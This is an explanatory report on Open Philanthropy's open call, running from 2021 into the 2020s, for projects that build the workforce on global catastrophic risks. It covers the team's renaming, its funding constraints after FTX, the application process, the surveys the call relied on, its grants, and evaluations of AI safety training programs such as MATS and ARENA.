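# Open Philanthropy's 2023 open call to grow capacity for reducing global catastrophic risks

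## The funder, the team and the origin of the call

Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organization in San Francisco, renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. For several years it ran an open call for projects that bring people into work on global catastrophic risks and support them there. A global catastrophic risk (GCR) is a risk of severe harm to people on a global scale, such as an engineered pandemic or a disaster caused by advanced AI. An open call, or request for proposals (RFP), is a public invitation to apply for funding. This one funded capacity building, also known as field-building, which means increasing the number, skills and connections of people working on a problem rather than doing the research or policy work itself.

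The call dates from July 16, 2021, when Asya Bergal and Claire Zabel (2021) invited applications in *Open Philanthropy is seeking proposals for outreach projects*, a post on an online forum for effective altruists. By 2023–24 Open Philanthropy had reworded the call to focus on catastrophic risks. It does not seem to have launched a separate call in 2023, so the "2023 call" is best understood as the 2021 call in its later wording.

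Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find out how to do the most good. Many of its members hold some version of longtermism, the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority. Longtermists have a special reason to worry about catastrophes, since a bad enough one would destroy humanity's future as well as harm people alive today. But people can want to avoid a pandemic that kills billions without being longtermists, and much of the change in the call's wording reflects this.

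### Open Philanthropy and its money

Open Philanthropy began as GiveWell Labs, a project of the charity evaluator GiveWell, and became independent in 2017. Its primary funders are Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a cofounder of Facebook (now Meta), and most of the money comes through their foundation, Good Ventures. In *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024*, Open Philanthropy's chief executive, Alexander Berger (2024), stressed that the organization recommends grants and does not ultimately control the money behind them, though Tuna and Moskovitz pay close attention to its advice.

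Open Philanthropy recommended over $650 million in grants in 2022, according to *Our Progress in 2022 and Plans For 2023* (Berger, 2023). By the end of that year, roughly 70% of its total funding had gone to global health and wellbeing, which includes farm animal welfare and scientific research, and 30% to what it then called its "longtermist" portfolio. It picks causes that are important, neglected by other funders and open to progress. On its team page, *Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building*, it describes global catastrophic risks as ones that "could endanger billions of people", with a special focus on biosecurity and advanced AI.

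### Why people, and why an open call

In March 2022, Zabel, who led the team behind the call, set out the case for spending on people. Zabel (2022) wrote in *Update from Open Philanthropy's Longtermist EA Movement-Building team* that, in her experience, most projects working directly on longtermist priorities lacked people who shared their aims and suited the work. Money was available, but there were too few grantmakers to direct it. Her team therefore tried to enlarge and support the pool of people who could reduce risks, rather than reduce any risk itself.

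This is a practitioner's judgment, and Zabel gave no count of unfilled posts. She also observed that EA organizations competed for the most promising candidates even though they had many more applicants than jobs. If she was right, the shortage was of people with particular abilities and aims, and a project that simply produced more applicants might do little to relieve it.

Bergal and Zabel had somewhat more evidence that outreach could change what people did with their careers. Open Philanthropy had surveyed about 200 people whom its advisers thought capable of good longtermist work, most of whom had recently made career changes that the team welcomed. On average, they had first met EA or similar ideas at age 20. They named EA groups more often than anything else when asked what had most increased their expected impact, and university groups accounted for most of that effect. The survey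 suggests that such groups mattered to people who ended up in the field, but it cannot show how many others went to the same meetings and did nothing further, because Open Philanthropy chose its respondents for their promise.

Open Philanthropy finds most of its grants through its own searching and networking. Coefficient Giving's *Apply for Funding* still gives proactive research as the main source. Berger described open calls as a different approach that might turn up opportunities Open Philanthropy would otherwise have missed. Several open calls appeared within a short time. By March 2022, Zabel's team had separate calls for outreach projects, new university courses, people early in their careers and undergraduate scholarships. On the health side, the Regranting Challenge offered $150 million to other foundations' programs.

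Zabel explained her team's calls mainly in terms of staff time. In earlier years she had spent much of her effort deciding whether each grant was good enough to make, but she came to think that most were. The fifth evaluation of the same organization taught her much less than the first, her team's research suggested that past grants had brought in promising people at a reasonable rate, and the money available to longtermists had grown. She thought more scrutiny would rarely have changed a decision, while time spent creating new ways to apply might lead to grants that nobody had yet thought of.

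The team therefore began to judge its calls for short-term support by how much good work they would yield per hour of staff time, rather than mainly per dollar as before. Zabel illustrated the tradeoff by comparing a scholarship, which gives money directly to a student, with a grant to 80,000 Hours, which pays for advisers who talk to people about their careers. She expected the scholarship to do less good per dollar but to use very little of the advisers' and grantmakers' labor, which she considered scarcer than money. The argument depends on money being plentiful, as it was in March 2022.

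### From "the long-term future" to catastrophic risks

In 2021 Bergal and Zabel addressed people who wanted to enlarge the community "motivated to improve the long-term future". They explained in a footnote that they wanted a larger pool of talent for longtermist work and had not thought through how valuable the same projects would be from other points of view. Open Philanthropy's later page keeps most of the original text on programs for young people, with a few phrases changed.

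| Passage | July 2021 | Later page |
|---|---|---|
| What makes a young person promising | Ability to "improve the long-term future" | Ability to "reduce global catastrophic risks or otherwise improve the long-term future" |
| Order of the topics a program might cover | EA, rationality, longtermism, global catastrophic risks | EA, rationality, global catastrophic risks, longtermism |
| Who is scarce in the places a program should reach | People motivated to improve the long-term future | People motivated to reduce global catastrophic risks |
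| Promise sought in participants aged 15 to 25 | Ability to improve the long-term future | Unchanged |

The phrase "or otherwise" makes preventing catastrophes one way among others of improving the long-term future, so on its face the new text excluded nothing that the old one had allowed. But the emphasis changed, and perhaps also who would see the call as meant for them. A biology student worried about pandemics could now read the opening sentence without first forming a view about the distant future. The editing was uneven. One criterion still refers only to the long-term future, and the list of past grants still includes "the recent EA Debate Championship", as it did in 2021. These look like revisions to a standing page rather than a description of a new program written from scratch.

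The date of the revision is less certain. In August 2022 Eli Rose, a member of the team, renewed the invitation on the forum. Rose (2022), in *[AMA] Open Philanthropy is still seeking proposals for outreach and community-building projects*, widened the title but still described the goal as making the long-term future as good as possible. Zabel (2023), in *EA and Longtermism*, still used the team's longtermist name on June 2, 2023, but the team had a new name by late September. The best guess is that the call's text changed around the same time as the team's name, in the middle of 2023, but the edit could have come some months earlier or later.

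There is better evidence that no new program began that year. Open Philanthropy's autumn 2023 newsletter advertised more than 20 jobs in its catastrophic-risk teams and mentioned existing funding for community building, but announced no new call for it. In spring 2024 the team page described the program differently again, as a request for proposals "focused on engaging young people or developing/distributing content". When the team eventually replaced the program, Open Philanthropy's *Funding for work that builds capacity to address risks from transformative AI* referred to it as "our 2021 request for proposals for outreach projects". The team evidently regarded it as one call throughout.

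### The team and its new name

Nick Beckstead ran this area of grantmaking part-time until early 2019, when Zabel took over. Bastian Stern and Rose joined her in 2020, and Bergal in 2021. These four made up the whole team in March 2022. The team committed about $60 million in 2021, up from about $17 million in 2019.

Zabel led the team for more than five years. She stepped down in early 2024, after looking for a chance to do so for about a year. Berger announced in *Introducing Open Philanthropy's New Leadership Team* that Rose would become a program officer and lead the team temporarily during the search for a permanent head. Open Philanthropy's May 2025 staff list shows Rose and Stern as program officers and Bergal as a senior program associate.

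The team's formal name before the change was "Effective Altruism Community Growth (Longtermism)", although its members used several variants. The new name, Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building, no longer mentioned effective altruism or longtermism. The change was part of Open Philanthropy's renaming of its whole "Longtermism" portfolio in 2023. Ajeya Cotra and colleagues (2023) answered a question about the reason in *AMA*, an online question session that October. Cotra, who led the work on technical AI safety, said that people did not need a longtermist philosophy to work on risks from AI and biology, and that the change implied no particular shift in strategy. Luke Muehlhauser, who led AI governance grantmaking, added that "global catastrophic risks" had been the original name. Open Philanthropy was using it for this group of causes before it had its own blog. In a footnote the following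 March, Open Philanthropy added that calling AI and biological risks "long-term" issues was misleading because they could threaten many lives in the near future.

Tom Barnes (2023), in *Tom Barnes's Quick takes*, criticized a general retreat from longtermist language and cited the team's renaming as one sign of it. He guessed that concern about public relations explained almost all of the retreat. Recruiting people for one reason while privately holding another seemed to him somewhat deceptive. He also objected that the phrase "global catastrophic risk" covers both a disaster that kills 99% of humanity and allows a recovery and one that kills everybody, though many longtermists consider the first vastly less bad. The phrase also leaves out attempts to improve the far future that have nothing to do with catastrophes.

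Zabel answered that for her this was not mostly about public relations. In the summer of 2022, she had drafted an argument for talking less about EA and longtermism. That was before the scandal of November 2022 damaged EA's reputation, so the scandal cannot have been her first motive, though she may have had earlier worries about image. She thought people doing outreach often cared mainly about catastrophic risks or AI and had kept using the older vocabulary out of habit. Since writing the draft, she had come to expect powerful AI sooner, which strengthened her preference for the new term. A commenter named Vanessa made what may be the stronger reply to Barnes when she said that she worked on technical AI safety and was not a longtermist. If the field already included such people and the aim was to attract more of them, the broader name was more accurate.

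### Less money and too few staff

The scandal was the collapse of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had quickly become a major funder of work on catastrophic risks through the FTX Future Fund. Open Philanthropy had received no money from FTX, but it had been counting on the Future Fund to support the same field, eventually with tens of billions of dollars. Open Philanthropy's own available assets had already been falling, and they lost almost half their value over 2022, largely because Meta stock fell. By March 2024 they had regained about half of the loss.

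These two shocks had opposing effects. With less money of its own, Open Philanthropy had to be choosier, and in November 2022 it paused most new longtermist commitments. Holden Karnofsky (2023) announced the end of the pause on January 30, 2023, in *We're no longer "pausing most new longtermist funding commitments"*. But with the Future Fund gone, good projects that would have found money elsewhere now had none, so each additional dollar could do more. Berger used a simple model in which the value achieved in a field grows with the logarithm of total funding *F*, so the value of one more dollar is proportional to 1/*F* and doubles when *F* halves. Berger estimated that the collapse had cut expected future funding for catastrophic risks by more than half. Open Philanthropy kept a higher standard for its grants and planned to roughly double its spending on these risks over several years, if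 it could find enough projects that met the standard.

Open Philanthropy needed more staff to find and assess grants. Zabel's team had led the effort to bring in applications from organizations that had lost the Future Fund's support, and public interest in AI was producing more proposals across the field. On September 26, 2023 (the date in its index of posts), Open Philanthropy opened a hiring round for all of its catastrophic-risk teams. Open Philanthropy (2023) wrote that the teams "feel pinched". It had turned down potentially promising opportunities because it lacked time to investigate them, and thought it was probably misallocating tens of millions of dollars that it could have allocated better with more hours of work. The capacity-building team alone advertised five kinds of job, including a specialist in AI safety and another in university groups. Cotra (2023), in *New roles on my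 team*, described all the catastrophic-risk teams as heavily constrained.

Berger later accepted that Open Philanthropy had hired too slowly. Its grantmaking on catastrophic risks had grown more than sevenfold between 2019 and 2022, while the number of program staff had only doubled. Zabel had listed slow hiring among her own mistakes in March 2022. The staff shortage meant that the open call faced different constraints from those she had described when money was abundant. In August 2022 Rose wrote that the number and quality of applications, not funding, limited the program. A year later the standard for a grant was higher, and staff had little time to evaluate applications.

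## What the call offered and how applications were decided

Bergal and Zabel wanted programs that would introduce promising young people to catastrophic risks and related ideas, and projects that would bring good material on these subjects to a large audience.

### Programs for gifted young people

Bergal and Zabel were mainly interested in people aged 15 to 25 who were unusually gifted in science and mathematics, economics, philosophy, writing, speaking or debate. They hoped that some would go on to research AI alignment (the problem of making AI systems reliably do what their designers want), work on biological risks or reach senior posts in national security. Applicants could propose a summer camp, scholarship, seminar, retreat or something else. Whatever the format, Bergal and Zabel thought participants should meet people already working on these problems.

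Open Philanthropy preferred programs that might eventually reach hundreds or even tens of thousands of people a year, although it expected to advise newcomers to start with a small pilot. It also wanted programs to reach people who had few other ways into the field, and to have staff who could discuss new ideas with young people while respecting their intellectual independence.

The call described several hypothetical projects. One was a monthly AI safety workshop for computer science undergraduates. Similar workshops, known as AIRCS, already existed and had influenced some careers, but Bergal and Zabel doubted that they had reached all the strongest students. Another project combined a one-week summer program on effective altruism in Berkeley with a $20,000 merit scholarship. Applicants would write an essay and attend an interview, partly to screen out people who only wanted the money. Bergal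 and Zabel warned that none of these projects was likely to work exactly as written, because they had not done the detailed planning a founder would have to do.

### Spreading good material

For the other kind of project, Open Philanthropy would consider funding podcasts, YouTube channels, free online courses, magazines and books, including fiction. It especially encouraged work in major languages other than English. Bergal and Zabel suspected that many applicants would achieve more by promoting existing work with a good record than by making something new. They suggested advertising the 80,000 Hours podcast to students, or sending free books to anyone with an American university email address.

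A reader who commented on Bergal and Zabel's copy of the call on LessWrong, a forum about rationality, was already doing something similar. The reader described advertising AXRP, a podcast on AI safety research, for about $5 per new subscriber. That is cheap, but the team cared about career changes, and nobody knew how many subscribers would make one.

The scope had broadened by August 2022. Rose's list of projects the team wanted included outreach focused only on AI safety, work on rationality, and projects outside the English-speaking West. He also told a commenter that a focus on mid-career technology workers would not rule a project out, so the age range was evidently a preference rather than a requirement.

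### The survey behind the call

Bergal and Zabel thought young people were more open to new ideas because they had fewer commitments. Their main evidence was the survey Open Philanthropy ran between September and November 2020.

The advisers who recommended respondents worked in fields such as AI safety and biosecurity. As a rough test, Open Philanthropy told them to consider whether they would give up a one-time $150,000 donation to their second-favorite organization to keep a candidate from being shut out of the field. Open Philanthropy invited 242 people, offered each $200, and received 217 responses to a questionnaire that took perhaps three hours. About 90% responded, so the people who declined cannot have distorted the results much, and the choice of whom to invite matters far more.

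The "average" age of 20 at which respondents first encountered EA or similar ideas is the median; the mean in Open Philanthropy's fuller results was about 21. About 27% had encountered the ideas by age 18, but only 9% had by 16, the age that respondents on average considered best for them personally. Many said that an earlier introduction would have helped them plan their time at university. They were judging in hindsight and were presumably glad to have found the ideas, so their opinions are weaker evidence than their actual histories. Bergal and Zabel acknowledged that some high-school outreach projects had reported less success, but gave these reports little weight because the projects had been less selective. They may have been right, though the direct evidence for selective high-school programs was fairly thin at the time. It was largely praise from several respondents for SPARC and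 ESPR, two existing summer programs for gifted teenagers.

On one measure, university groups received between 65% and 75% of the credit that survey respondents gave to EA groups of all kinds. Bergal and Zabel reported in a 2022 post on funding for student organizers that EA groups of all kinds received 6–7% of the credit given to all EA-related influences, on the measure Zabel thought most suitable. University groups would therefore account for 4–5% of that total. This is a good result, since the survey asked about 34 influences and an even split would give each about 3%.

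Open Philanthropy found that groups at Oxford, Cambridge, Stanford and Harvard received 44% of the credit given to all groups, or 53% when it gave more weight to respondents whose careers it considered more valuable. These groups were older than many others. Some respondents had founded or run the groups they credited, which is a different experience from attending one.

Without a comparison group, the survey cannot show how much contact with a group raises the chance of success. Bayes' rule makes the gap clear:

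P(success | group) / P(success) = P(group | success) / P(group)

The first term on the right-hand side is 71%, because 155 of the 217 survey respondents had had some contact with a local group. The other term is the share of all comparable people, successful or not, who had such contact. If that share were also 71%, contact with a group would make no difference to the odds. If it were 10%, people who had contact would be about seven times as likely to succeed as the average. Even then, some of the difference would be due to keen people seeking out groups. The advisers' choices may also have inflated the 71%, if the advisers knew many of their candidates through EA groups.

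Open Philanthropy partly avoided this problem by asking people directly what had helped them, but it still heard only from those who had stayed. In *Introduction & Takeaways*, Rose described the results as mostly "success stories" and noted that anyone EA had completely put off would not have been in the sample. He did no significance testing and treated the survey as one of several inputs to the team's decisions.

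As a rough check, 25.6% of respondents to Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2020*, which was open to the wider EA community, named EA groups among the largest influences on their ability to do good. Personal contacts, the 80,000 Hours website and GiveWell were each named more often. The two surveys had different questions and respondents, so the rankings are not strictly comparable, but groups seem to have mattered in both.

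### From pre-proposal to decision

Applicants first sent a pre-proposal, mainly a project description of fewer than 750 words. If the team was interested, it invited them to send more information. People unsure whether they wanted to start anything could ask for a planning grant, which would pay for up to three months of developing and testing an idea. Applicants could submit several ideas, and people without one could offer to help with somebody else's project. The team intended to reply to everyone within two months.

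The call had no deadline, and the team promised at least a month's notice before it closed the form. Bergal told a reader that Open Philanthropy had "no set maximum" for total annual spending and that she expected promising applications to run out before the money did. A single project could have an annual budget of millions of dollars. With the applicant's permission, the team could also refer a proposal to the EA Infrastructure Fund or the Long-Term Future Fund, two other funders of similar work.

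These terms were generous by Open Philanthropy's usual standards. It said on its general funding page in 2023 that it almost never funded unsolicited proposals outside programs like this one.

The team later described how it handled applications in Open Philanthropy's *What to expect when applying for a grant from the GCRCB team*. It might send written questions, arrange a call or consult outside advisers, and it aimed to decide most applications within eight weeks. After approval, an American nonprofit could generally expect payment within a month of supplying the necessary details, while universities and foreign organizations often had to wait for further checks. Neither this guidance nor the call contained a scoring scheme, so applicants had to infer the standard from the preferred features and past grants.

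The only detailed figures on outcomes cover roughly the first 13 months. Rose counted 94 applications by August 2022, although the introduction to Rose's post gives 93. About 24 had no apparent connection to effective altruism or longtermism.

| Outcome | Applications | Share of the 70 relevant applications |
|---|---|---|
| Funded | 25 | 36% |
| Rejected | 28 | 40% |
| Referred to another fund | 15 | 21% |
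| Still under evaluation | 1 | 1% |
| Apparently withdrawn | 1 | 1% |

The team funded 27% of all applications, 36% of the relevant ones, and 47% of the 53 that it either funded or rejected itself. Rose did not report how many of the 15 referred projects received money elsewhere. If all of them did, the share of relevant projects funded would rise to 57%.

The grants totaled more than $5 million, an average of over $200,000 each, though a few large ones could account for much of the total. The call received 70 relevant applications in 13 months, or between five and six a month. That seems modest for a call with no spending limit, and it fits Rose's view that the program needed more good applications.

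Open Philanthropy does not seem to have published a similar breakdown for any later period. The first-year rate is a poor guide to an applicant's chances in the tighter conditions of 2023.

### Other ways to apply

Open Philanthropy had five companion programs open for at least part of 2023, and for many people who wanted to do this kind of work, one of those was more suitable than the open call.

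| Program | Who could apply | What it paid for |
|---|---|---|
| University Organizer Fellowship | Organizers of student groups at any university, whether or not they were students | Organizers' time and group expenses |
| Course development grants | Academics | Development of new university courses, including online ones |
| Career development and transition funding | Individuals at any stage of their careers | Graduate study, unpaid internships, independent study and similar steps |
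| Translation funding | Translators, or people who would supervise them | Translation of relevant web content from English |
| Undergraduate scholarships | Strong students going abroad to a top American or British university | An undergraduate degree |

A student group would use the University Organizer Fellowship, which was open to groups on AI safety or rationality as well as effective altruism. In 2024 Open Philanthropy offered American undergraduates a full-time equivalent of $45,000 to $80,000 a year, and other organizers in the US $60,000 to $95,000, though Bergal wrote in 2022 that most grants had been for 15 hours a week or less. Group expenses commonly ran from $2,000 to $40,000 a year, and a group could request money for these without anyone applying for the fellowship.

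By August 2022 the team had offered funding to 47 (60%) of the 78 organizers it had evaluated directly. Bergal cared most about whether organizers were open-minded and understood their subject. She was wary of ambitious organizers with a weak grasp of the material, because they could misrepresent important ideas to more people.

A professor planning a course on AI alignment or pandemics could apply for a course development grant. Open Philanthropy asked for a one-page outline, a short reading list, a budget and a CV, and expected to give mid-career academics about $30,000 to $50,000. It hoped grantees would teach the course at least three times but did not require this. The main call also covered free online courses and was probably the better route for someone outside a university.

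The career program began in 2020 with a focus on graduate study. Open Philanthropy later widened the program's description to match what it was already funding, and explicitly included people further into their careers. For example, a machine learning engineer could ask for six months of support to explore jobs in AI safety.

The translation program shows how staff time limited what the team could fund. Open Philanthropy raised the minimum commitment from 5 to 20 hours a week in March 2023 and ended its part-time grants on November 7. By then it had made about 40 grants totaling about $950,000, or roughly $24,000 each. It said the team lacked the capacity to continue this way, and invited larger projects run by people who would manage translators full-time. These applicants were to use the team's general application, which was also open to anyone whose project suited the team's goals but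 fit none of its programs.

Most of these terms did not last. In January 2025 Open Philanthropy stopped accepting applications from EA student groups and stopped paying undergraduate organizers. It closed the student-group program on July 22, 2025, according to Coefficient Giving's *University Group Funding*. That day, *Introducing the Pathfinder Fellowship* (Covarrubias and Topaz, 2025) announced that Kairos, a smaller organization that supports AI safety groups, was taking over the funding of those groups' organizers. Coefficient Giving has also closed the course grants for the foreseeable future, but its career funding was still open in July 2026.

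### Objections to recruiting gifted young people

Adam Steinberg, a reader of the original call, objected in November 2021 that it mainly targeted students at elite schools and elite students elsewhere. He thought it neglected people who would enter other professions, including those who would never attend university. He argued that charities need staff at many levels, and that people in many occupations can bring these ideas into their work, giving and politics.

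The call did favor people who lacked access to the field, but mainly those who lived far from its centers or did not speak English. In its example of a summer school in Oxford, organizers would select students by their Olympiad participation, test scores or competitive awards. Rose gave a similar answer to a question about diversity in 2022, writing that the team was interested in many kinds and was particularly excited about outreach in non-Western and non-English-speaking countries. Such outreach does not really answer Steinberg, because a program can recruit in many more countries and still accept only prizewinners.

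A better defense is that the team wanted to fill particular jobs, such as AI alignment researcher, that may well require unusual technical ability. This is plausible for researchers but less convincing for the organizers, managers and communicators whom Bergal and Zabel also hoped to find, since mathematics competitions do not test the abilities those jobs require. The survey is also inconclusive. Oxford, Cambridge, Stanford and Harvard may have done well in it because their students had more to offer, or because their groups were older and the advisers knew more people from them.

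The risk of harm to participants is more serious because some would be as young as 15. Bergal and Zabel called this a sensitive area and warned that programs could put young people in situations where they had bad experiences. Open Philanthropy kept the warning in the later text and referred applicants to the community health team at the Centre for Effective Altruism, which supports effective altruism groups. But applicants did not have to take that advice, and the call contained no specific rules on supervision or parental consent.

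Open Philanthropy imposed some requirements elsewhere. On the University Organizer Fellowship form, it asked applicants to agree to read guidance on members' wellbeing if they received funding, and further advice if the money was for an overnight event. The team's later guidance also required organizations outside universities to confirm, before receiving a grant, that they intended to meet minimum standards for their internal policies. Reading guidance is a fairly weak safeguard, though the team could also ask about supervision when it followed up on a pre-proposal.

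The essay and interview for the hypothetical $20,000 scholarship were meant to identify applicants with a genuine interest in effective altruism, but they would also give a teenager a strong financial reason to profess that interest. Similarly, Bergal and Zabel worried in their 2022 post on student organizers that higher pay would attract people who did not share the team's goals. They hoped that more staff would help them avoid funding applicants who were only pretending to share them. They were mostly concerned with protecting the program from insincere applicants, and much less with how the incentive might affect young people who were still making up their minds.

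One of the call's hypothetical examples was a monthly four-day rationality workshop for promising young people. Open Philanthropy had little evidence on how often such programs did harm, and its survey would have missed the people most badly affected if they had left. Among those who stayed, Rose found that organizations and writings associated with rationality tended to draw negative responses more often than others, although some had also done respondents a lot of good.

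## What the team funded and what is known of the results

### Projects from the call

The call had funded 25 projects by August 2022, and Rose named a few to show their variety. One was *Asterisk*, Clara Collier's new quarterly magazine of ideas from in and around effective altruism. Another was the Eon Essay Contest, in which students of high-school age and above competed for scholarship money by reading and writing about *The Precipice*, Toby Ord's book on existential risk. The Apollo Fellowship was a summer program that introduced young competitive debaters to subjects such as AI, longtermism and utilitarianism. EA groups in Brazil and Japan received money to translate articles, essays and videos into Portuguese and Japanese.

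Rose gave no amounts for these projects, and about 20 of the 25 remain unnamed. In its records of other grants from this period, the funder described what the money was for but not how the application arrived. A grant for a student workshop, for example, could have come through the call, the team's general application or a conversation with a grantmaker, so only the projects that Rose named can safely be credited to the call.

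### The team's other grants

The call was a small part of the team's work. In spring 2024, Open Philanthropy put the team's total at over 1,080 grants and $350 million across all years and programs. The call's first 13 months account for about 2% of those grants and 1.4% of the money, though its final share must be somewhat larger.

Student workshops and groups were a regular priority. The Global Challenges Project runs short residential workshops for people considering careers in AI safety or biosecurity. Open Philanthropy supported the project in March 2023 and later paid for some of these workshops. Good Ventures also lists an undated grant for the project's work with leaders of EA groups, which may be the March 2023 grant.

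The team also funded research fellowships. *University of Chicago — Existential Risk Laboratory Fellowship Program (2023)*, Longterm Wiki's copy of the funder's record, describes a summer program for undergraduates and graduate students that the team had first supported in June 2022. Open Philanthropy's grant list includes a larger fellowship in Cambridge, run by the Existential Risks Alliance (ERA), and a very small grant to the group EffiSciences. Both are listed beside grants labeled 2023, so they probably date from about then.

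Support for technical training grew quickly. The Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator (ARENA) teaches the machine-learning skills that technical safety work requires. Its 2025 grant (Open Philanthropy, 2025) was about ten times the size of its 2023 grant (Longterm Wiki, 2026). Open Philanthropy (2024) also announced grants to ARENA and to BlueDot Impact, which runs online courses, but its newsletter did not give the amounts.

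| Recipient | What the money paid for | Amount | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global Challenges Project | Summer program for EA group leaders, mentoring and other community building | $687,589 | Undated | Good Ventures |
| Global Challenges Project | Student workshops on risks from AI and biotechnology | $441,000 | After March 2023 | Open Philanthropy |
| University of Chicago | Existential Risk Laboratory summer fellowship | $285,000 | May 2023 | Longterm Wiki |
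| ERA | Cambridge fellowship | $822,620 | Probably 2023 | Open Philanthropy |
| EffiSciences | Programs on existential risk | $9,600 | Probably 2023 | Open Philanthropy |
| ARENA | Technical AI safety training | $98,186 | November 2023 | Longterm Wiki |
| ARENA | Technical AI safety training | £817,200 (about $1 million) | 2025 | Open Philanthropy |

Some grants on the same list had little to do with training, including $40,000 for the rights to a book on effective altruism, $30,000 for technical support to nonprofits and $57,500 for preliminary work on a film project. The team later came to focus mostly on AI. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (Bergal, 2026) lists among the team's largest grantees BlueDot, 80,000 Hours, the Centre for Effective Altruism and MATS, a fellowship that pairs trainee AI safety researchers with experienced mentors.

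### The team's own evidence

Zabel's confidence in the team's past grants rested partly on unpublished analysis. She also estimated that, even among the grants worth making, the best tenth did at least ten times as much good per dollar as the worst tenth. If so, the $350 million total is a poor measure of how much the team achieved.

She worried that the team would come to favor projects with impressive numbers, such as very large audiences, over more targeted help for a few exceptional people. She also thought she had probably made the mistake of asking grantees for too much information for too long. These concerns may partly explain why the programs the team funded published so little of the kind of evidence critics later wanted.

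New outreach projects were starting much faster than before, and Zabel said she would become a lot more pessimistic about much of the team's work if the EA and longtermist community showed no early signs of faster growth within a year or two. Bergal did not return to this test in 2026. Her main evidence was a 2023 survey similar to the one behind the original call.

The team asked 329 people who were working on catastrophic risks, or seemed likely to, for the four most important influences on their careers. Respondents could give any answer, such as "my partner". According to Bergal, 60% listed at least one program or organization that the team was funding. University groups were listed most often (25%), followed by 80,000 Hours (20%) and EA conferences (12%).

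Bergal acknowledged that the team had found respondents in an ad hoc way, partly through organizations that do capacity building, and that the respondents knew who was asking. The 60% figure also depends on how much of the field the team funded, since anyone who credited 80,000 Hours counted toward it regardless of how much of that organization's budget came from the team. A funder that supported every program in the field would score very well even if its money had made little difference to any of them.

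The survey had no comparison group, and its answers mostly reflected events from 2020 to 2022, so we can't learn much from it about the grants in the table. None of the projects that Rose named appears in Bergal's list of common influences, which includes those with as few as five mentions. Their absence is weak evidence against them, because the call's projects were new and many of their participants would still have been in school.

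The Apollo Fellowship seems to appear in one of the career histories that Bergal collected, though as an employer. Aric Floyd taught at "the Apollo program in the UK", which is probably the same program, and a former colleague later brought him into video production at 80,000 Hours. Bergal said she had partly cherry-picked these histories.

### What the funded programs report

MATS has published more about its alumni than most. *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* (utilistrutil, 2024) reports a survey of people from its first four programs. Of the 72 who replied (46% of alumni), 78% were working on AI alignment or control in a job, in an internship or independently. The share among all alumni could be anywhere from about 36%, if none of those who didn't reply worked in the field, to about 90%, if all of them did.

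MATS surveyed alumni again in the third quarter of 2025 and received 123 replies. It analyzed 106 of them by cohort, and by its figures about 64% of those alumni had published something since the program. The results table shows that between 83% and 100% of each cohort worked at an AI safety organization, but the accompanying text gives a range of 50% to 80% or more. MATS also concluded that alumni credited contacts and credentials more often than skills, although better skills were the most common answer in its table. MATS considered the survey an upper bound on its impact, because engaged and successful alumni were more likely to reply.

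ARENA surveyed all 29 participants about their learning at the start and end of its program in January and February 2026. Their average confidence on a ten-point scale rose from 3.7 to 7.0 in mechanistic interpretability (the study of how a neural network works internally), from 4.0 to 7.0 in reinforcement learning, and from 4.5 to 7.9 in evaluating language models. Participants estimated that they would have needed about nine weeks to learn alone what ARENA taught in four.

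These are large gains, even allowing for participants rating themselves generously on the last day of a course they enjoyed. The career results are less informative. Four participants were in recruitment processes for technical safety jobs, and another 24 were applying or planned to. But before the program, participants rated their confidence that this was the right career at 8.3 out of 10, and it rose only to 8.7. ARENA had deliberately chosen people likely to pursue AI safety, so it can't be credited with much of their interest, though it may have made them faster and more capable.

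Christopher Clay avoided the problem of survey nonresponse by using public profiles. For *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, he collected 647 profiles of people from nine fellowships, including 218 from MATS and 84 from ERA, and found that about 80% were still in AI safety. He called this figure "directional" because he had judged the jobs quickly and without a formal definition. The profiles also covered only people who had listed a fellowship on LinkedIn, and people who left the field may be less likely to list one. About 11% had gone on to a second fellowship, which might mean useful further training or a shortage of jobs.

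Kairos, which took over both the team's funding of AI safety groups and the Global Challenges Project, used a similar method. Kairos searched its records and found about 80 former participants in full-time jobs at organizations it considered central to AI safety, but it did not say what share of all participants this was. None of these studies had a comparison group.

### How much would have happened anyway

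*Do AI safety talent programmes work?* (Thomas-Walters, 2026) audited the published evaluations of 17 programs, including MATS, ARENA, BlueDot, ERA, Kairos and the Global Challenges Project. None of the programs had compared its participants with rejected applicants or any other group, or chosen its outcome measures before a cohort began. Only two gave the response rate for the survey behind their claims. Laura Thomas-Walters is an evaluation specialist who was new to AI safety and had no stake in the programs.

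In her view, a job placement adds to the field only if the person would not have got there otherwise and the employer could not have hired somebody equally good. Most of the published evidence concerns the first condition, and even that evidence is weak. In MATS's 2024 survey, 78% of respondents said that their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without the program, which combines two very different degrees of confidence. About 30% would have taken part without a stipend. Thomas-Walters suspected that people this motivated would often have entered the field anyway.

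Estimates of BlueDot's impact depend heavily on these assumptions. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding* credits BlueDot with reaching more than 7,000 people, nearly 1,000 of whom have full-time safety jobs. 80,000 Hours reasoned that if the courses made each of those nearly 1,000 people 10% more likely to enter the field, BlueDot would be responsible for the equivalent of nearly 100 careers, an excellent result for a staff of seven. But the 10% is a guess, and if employers could have filled half of those jobs with equally good people, the estimate would fall by half. 80,000 Hours is also one of the team's largest grantees, and Bergal commented on a draft of the article.

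Evidence on the second condition is mixed. 80,000 Hours argues that employers often see a large gap between their best and second-best candidates, which would make an additional strong applicant valuable. MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025 and found that extremely selective hiring was keeping promising people out. Kairos and Constellation, a research center in Berkeley, expected about 2,000 people to complete research fellowships in 2026, but only about 300 to complete other kinds. An additional junior researcher may therefore contribute less than in 2023, while an additional person who can manage projects or start organizations may contribute more.

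Ryan Kidd, the director of MATS, replied to Thomas-Walters that the program mainly tries to speed up talented people's careers and does not need to be the only reason they are hired. This is a more modest claim and probably easier to defend. In the 2024 survey, 10% of alumni said MATS had brought a publication forward by more than six months, and 14% said by one to six months. Thomas-Walters pointed out that Kidd's claim could be tested by comparing how long participants and similar applicants take to find their first safety job.

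She proposes using a regression discontinuity. Programs score applicants and accept those above a cutoff. Applicants just above and just below the cutoff should be very similar, so a sudden difference in their later careers at the cutoff would probably be an effect of the program. Many outcomes are visible online, and a study could use past applicants, with suitable protection for their data.

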